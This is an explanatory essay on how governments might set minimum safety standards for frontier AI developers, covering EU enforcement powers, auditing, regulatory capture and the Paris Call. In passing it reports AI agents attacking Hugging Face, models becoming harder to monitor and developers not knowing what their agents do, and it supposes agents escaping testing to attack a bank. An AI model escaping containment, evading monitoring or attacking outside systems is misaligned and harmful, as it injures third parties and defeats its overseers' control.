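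Management-based regulation suits catastrophic risk from AI well, because developers' systems vary and nobody can measure the yearly chance of a catastrophe. California's requirement that developers write and follow a safety framework is an example. This approach is less suitable for a filter that blocks dangerous requests, because officials can test how often the filter works and set a required result.

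Planning can help even when the law sets no targets. Several American states made factories plan how to use or release fewer toxic chemicals, and Massachusetts didn't require factories to carry out their plans. The economist Lori Bennear found that releases fell further at plants covered by such laws than at other plants, although the effect seemed to fade after several years.

The earlier example suggests that planning might help, but only up to a point. A developer that badly underestimated the risk dropped from level 2 to level 0. If planning corrected that mistake, the yearly cost to society would fall from $2,000 million to $600 million, which is most of the possible improvement. But the developer would still pay for only an eighth of the harm, so even honest planning would not take it to level 5. A floor is needed to address the costs that fall on other people.

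### Regulators know less than developers

Officials will never know a developer's systems as well as its own engineers do, but a regulator can demand documents, interview staff and test models itself. It can also compare companies using confidential records that their rivals can't see.

Britain and the United States have shown that governments can build some of this expertise. The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test developers' most capable models. In late 2024 they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. However, both rely on developers' cooperation, and neither sets a level that developers must meet. Their work is therefore stronger evidence that a government can test models than that it can set and enforce a minimum level.

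Other countries could borrow this expertise. At an international meeting in November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered to draw on the institute's knowledge, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Many countries would probably need the help. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and verifying compliance. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Public information may understate what governments can do, but a country that can't collect incident reports will struggle to judge whether its floor is too low.

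### What the European Commission has done with its powers

The European Union has gone furthest in giving a public body powers over developers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

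So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. The August requests covered topics such as how companies use outside experts to test their models, and every company replied, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

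According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the office sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November, almost four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She also said that companies sometimes seem not to know what their own agents are doing. This weakens the argument that developers should set the level because they know their systems best, but it is a problem for a regulator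 that depends on their reports.

The Commission's authority over tests is also in dispute. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the AI Act doesn't cover models that are still being tested. A Commission official replied that the Act begins to apply if such a model escapes and affects the EU market. On the official's reading, the Commission could act after an unreleased model had escaped, but it would have little basis for requiring stronger containment beforehand. Setting a minimum standard for testing would require a law that clearly covers tests.

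When the dispute arose in October, the Commission had neither found a breach nor imposed a penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Virkkunen has since said that formal investigations are possible. In November three civil society groups urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, including fines and removing models from the market. In their open letter, which Uuk summarises, they complain that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

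Four months is too short to judge how strict the Commission will be. But if it needs that long to ask detailed questions about an attack, it would struggle to revise a minimum level between model generations.

### Rules age quickly

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

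AI capabilities may advance fast enough to make a rule outdated before it takes effect. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Illinois signed its audit law in July 2026, but the first audits won't start until 2028. If the length of programming tasks that agents can complete kept tripling each year, it would grow about fivefold in those 18 months. The ability to complete longer tasks doesn't automatically make a model more dangerous, but a test that legislators wrote into law in 2026 could easily be too simple for the models of 2028.

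A floor that nobody updates gradually stops working. In the example with the high-risk developer, suppose better models double the potential harm every year. Each doubling raises both society's best level and the developer's own choice by one, so after three years the developer would choose level 5 without any law. A floor still at level 5 would change nothing, and the developer would again be three levels below society's best level. The outdated floor would do no damage in this example, but people might still believe it protected them.

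Legislatures can avoid some of this by writing the aim into the law and letting an agency update the tests. They could also make each technical rule expire unless the agency renews it. This would force regular reviews but also give companies regular chances to press for weaker rules.

Some requirements last longer than others. A duty to detect an escaped agent within ten minutes would make sense for many generations of models, but a list of approved tests might be out of date in months. Brundage and colleagues make a similar distinction for audits. They warn that some conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, so they say each finding should state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when they change. They recommend periodic reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after a serious incident or a new release, and continuous automated checks on systems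 that change quickly.

### Industry influence and the shortage of auditors

An agency may come to serve the industry it is meant to regulate, a problem known as regulatory capture. This can happen without bribery, because officials rely on companies for information and may hope to work for them later, and few members of the public take part in debates about technical standards. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a congressional investigation criticised both the regulator and Boeing.

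AI regulation looks vulnerable to capture because the leading developers are few and rich, and they employ many of the people who understand the technology. Defenders of a floor can reply that a fully captured regulator would set it at the level developers prefer, which is roughly the level they would choose without a regulator. But a captured regulator could be worse than none, because an official certificate might reassure customers who would otherwise have been careful, and large companies might obtain expensive rules that mainly burden small competitors.

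Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" to guard against this. They model it on the board that Congress created in 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, to supervise the auditors of listed companies. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also want to stop developers from shopping around for a favourable auditor and to require a waiting period for people moving between auditing firms and developers.

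All of these bodies would need experts, but a manageable number compared with the Pentagon's scheme for its suppliers, which failed because it needed too many. If twelve developers each needed ten specialists for six months a year, the auditors would need the equivalent of 60 full-time specialists. But developers want to hire the same people, and strict waiting periods would make auditing a less attractive job. A government could start by auditing only the few developers with the most dangerous models and expand as it trained more people.

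### Developers and countries that prefer laxer rules

A developer that dislikes one country's floor may threaten to leave. In the example, going from level 2 to level 5 costs $150 million a year. A developer that earned $1 billion a year in profit from European customers would lose far more by leaving than by complying. A small country whose customers brought in only $20 million would have much less power, unless it acted with other countries.

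A developer can't avoid rules by moving its headquarters if they apply to everyone who sells in the market, as the EU's do. These rules work less well before a model goes on sale. A company could train and test a model in a country with lax rules, and if its AI agents escaped there, they could still attack a European bank.

Governments may also keep their own standards low because they fear falling behind. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, and at a G7 summit President Emmanuel Macron of France called this a "strictly nationalist" reaction. Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the summit that countries needed an international forum to set accepted standards for testing. He said technology companies should not decide the matter alone.

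Macron sought an agreement through the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which several developers endorsed on 9 November. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) commits signatories to comply strictly with "rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". It also calls for official oversight and independent evaluation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and seven other companies have therefore accepted in principle that public authorities should set or approve the standard, but they have nothing to comply with in countries that have no such standard.

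ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) lists more specific promises. Developers will disclose known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate their models, and build in ways to shut the models down. Governments will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. The liability promise could eventually make developers pay for more of the damage they cause, if governments turn it into law.

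The declaration sets no common limits on risk, and *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power. The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Six countries signed: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, although the US treasury secretary took part in the meeting. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* notes that the participant list included no official EU representative, even though the Commission already has the enforcement powers the declaration lacks.

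Several EU ministers called for a global agreement on 1 December, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, and Hungary had earlier proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI laboratories. Such an agreement wouldn't need every country at first, because only a few have companies near the forefront of AI development, but it would need the United States and China. Until they join, countries that want a minimum safety standard can require it of companies selling in their markets, but this leaves much of the risk from training and testing to the countries where that work takes place.
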